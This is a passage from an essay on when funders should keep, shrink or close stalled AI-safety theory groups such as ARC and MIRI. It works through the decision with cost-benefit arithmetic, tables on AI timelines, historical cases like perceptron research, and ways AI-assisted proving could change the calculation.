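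Closing a group frees its members, who are usually the scarcest resource. The SRI engineers who gave up on Minos went on to build Shakey, and it would be hard to argue that they should have kept working on map symbols. Christiano acknowledges that ARC's researchers might also be more useful elsewhere. Existing safety methods may well be adequate, in which case the main danger is that companies apply them badly, and a talented theorist might do more good by helping companies apply them well.

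Funding also tends to continue after a field stops looking promising, as it did in the collapsed biomedical subfields that kept winning new grants. And waiting is worth less if little time is left, which was MIRI's main reason for giving up on its own team.

### A worked example

Suppose an obstacle has stopped the work of a group of five researchers. Keeping them together costs $1 million a year for five years, and the obstacle has a 20 percent chance of lifting in that time. If the group has disbanded before it lifts, restarting the work costs $6 million and takes three years. For simplicity, the group does nothing else useful while it waits, and it can resume as soon as the obstacle lifts.

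Keeping the group costs $5 million. In return, the funder has a 20 percent chance of saving the $6 million and avoiding the delay. If avoiding the delay is worth *V* million dollars, keeping the group pays when

0.2 × (6 + *V*) > 5

which means that *V* has to be more than 19. More generally, *V* must exceed *C*/*p* − *R*, where *C* is the total cost of keeping the group, *p* is the chance that the obstacle lifts, and *R* is the cost of a restart. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

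| Change to the example | Avoiding the delay must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| None | $19 million |
| 10% chance that the obstacle lifts | $44 million |
| 40% chance that the obstacle lifts | $6.5 million |
| Group costs $500,000 a year | $6.5 million |
| Group costs $2 million a year | $44 million |
| Restart costs $3 million | $22 million |
| Restart costs $12 million | $13 million |
| Ten-year wait, with a 36% chance that the obstacle lifts | $21.8 million |

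(The last row assumes that the second five years offer the same 20 percent chance as the first.)

*V* depends on the length of the delay. Spending $19 million to avoid a three-year delay works out at about $6.3 million a year. If a restart took only one year, the funder would have to value that year at $19 million.

The chance that the obstacle lifts strongly affects how valuable the work has to be, and it is the hardest number to estimate. Two reasonable people could easily put it at 10 and 40 percent, and they would then disagree almost sevenfold about the required value. An error about the cost of a restart affects the required value much less.

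If the group produces $400,000 worth of other useful results a year while it waits, the net cost falls to $3 million and the threshold to $9 million. If its members could instead do work elsewhere worth $400,000 a year more than they cost, the true cost rises to $7 million and the threshold to $29 million.

The case for waiting is weaker when AI timelines are either short or very long. Suppose the result would be worth $100 million if it arrived before very powerful AI, and nothing afterwards.

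| Arrival of powerful AI | Chance of being in time without the delay | Chance with the delay | Value of avoiding the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 20% | 10% | $10 million |
| Later | 60% | 35% | $25 million |
| Much later | 95% | 90% | $5 million |

Only the middle case, in which powerful AI is neither close nor far off, passes $19 million. If it is close, the result will probably be too late anyway, and if it is far off, three years make little difference.

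Funding a stalled field until it recovers can be expensive. In perceptron research, about 20 years passed between the exit of two of the three main groups and the spread of backpropagation. At the example's prices, keeping five people for that long would have cost $20 million. Even a funder who was certain that a training method would arrive would have needed to value the avoided delay at more than $14 million to justify keeping them. Avoiding the delay was surely worth far more than that, but nobody in 1966 could have been certain that a method would arrive.

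### Cheap proofs and good questions

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which could make it pointless to keep a group of theorists waiting. If AI systems could learn an abandoned agenda from its papers and restart it in six months for $1 million, the threshold in the example would rise from $6.3 million to $48 million per year of delay avoided ($24 million for the half year).

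The same systems could also make the group more productive. Suppose that, with their help, the five researchers produced $800,000 worth of useful results a year while waiting. Keeping the group would then have a net cost of $1 million over five years. At the original restart cost, this would be worthwhile even if the delay did no harm. If restarts also became cheap, the threshold would be $4 million.

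Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, expects automation to be unusually helpful for theory. According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Reed reports that Resolution plans to combine these models with expert mathematicians and scientists. Even a proof that an approach can't work could be useful, because it would let companies stop spending money on that approach. Resolution also argues that proofs help people choose which automated research to pursue.

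Christiano also uses AI heavily and is hiring someone to automate more of ARC's work. But he warns that AI systems may remain poor at strategy and conceptual research, and that people may struggle to understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem quickly enough to trust it. Both men lead organisations that employ theorists, so they have an interest in concluding that theorists will still matter.

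The history of agent foundations suggests that they are partly right. The field lacked a link from its proofs to neural networks, and a program that proves whatever statement it receives doesn't supply that link by itself. Somebody has to find a statement that, if true, would give people a reason to trust a real system. But an AI could work on well-defined problems, such as some of the open questions about tiling, from the published papers, so a funder has little reason to pay people to remember them.

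This argument is a reason for funders to keep two or three people who are good at choosing questions rather than pay a larger group to wait. AI systems may also learn to choose good questions, so a funder should reconsider every year or so rather than promise a decade of support.

### Between rescue and closure

Suppose the funder keeps two of the five researchers, for $400,000 a year, and this halves both the cost and the length of any restart. Keeping them for five years costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of saving $3 million and half the delay. This is the best choice if avoiding the full delay is worth between $14 million and $24 million. Below that range closure is better, and above it keeping all five is better. The result assumes that two people can preserve half of what the group could do, which is plausible for theorists but less so for a laboratory where each person runs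 a different machine.

Time-limited grants help when an early test is available. In the original example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the first year of work will show the obstacle to be permanent. If it doesn't, the chance that the obstacle lifts rises to 40 percent, so the overall chance is still 20 percent. A funder who stops after bad news spends $1 million half the time and $5 million the other half, or $3 million on average, and the threshold falls from $19 million to $9 million. The saving disappears if the funder continues despite bad news. It helps to agree on the test in writing before the grant begins, when nobody yet knows whom the result will disappoint.

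A written record costs much less than either. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind didn't think their results on sparse autoencoders suited a formal paper, but published them in a less polished form. Other teams could then avoid repeating the work, or check whether DeepMind had given up too soon. MIRI kept much of its later research secret, so newcomers can't use that work in the same way. A funder closing a group could pay for three more months in which its members write down what they tried, why each attempt failed and what would make them want to try again. For the five researchers in the example, that would cost $250,000. The conditions for trying again are probably the most valuable part of the record, because a later funder could use them to decide which obstacle to watch.

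Researchers can also take an agenda's methods into a field that already has jobs. A theorist from agent foundations could look for a post in game theory or cryptography, both of which the Alignment Project wants to support. But researchers who move may stop working on the original problem, as Widrow's group did when it took its learning rule into telecommunications. A funder could reduce that risk by paying for part of each person's time. One day a week from all five researchers would cost about $200,000 a year, if their new employers agreed.
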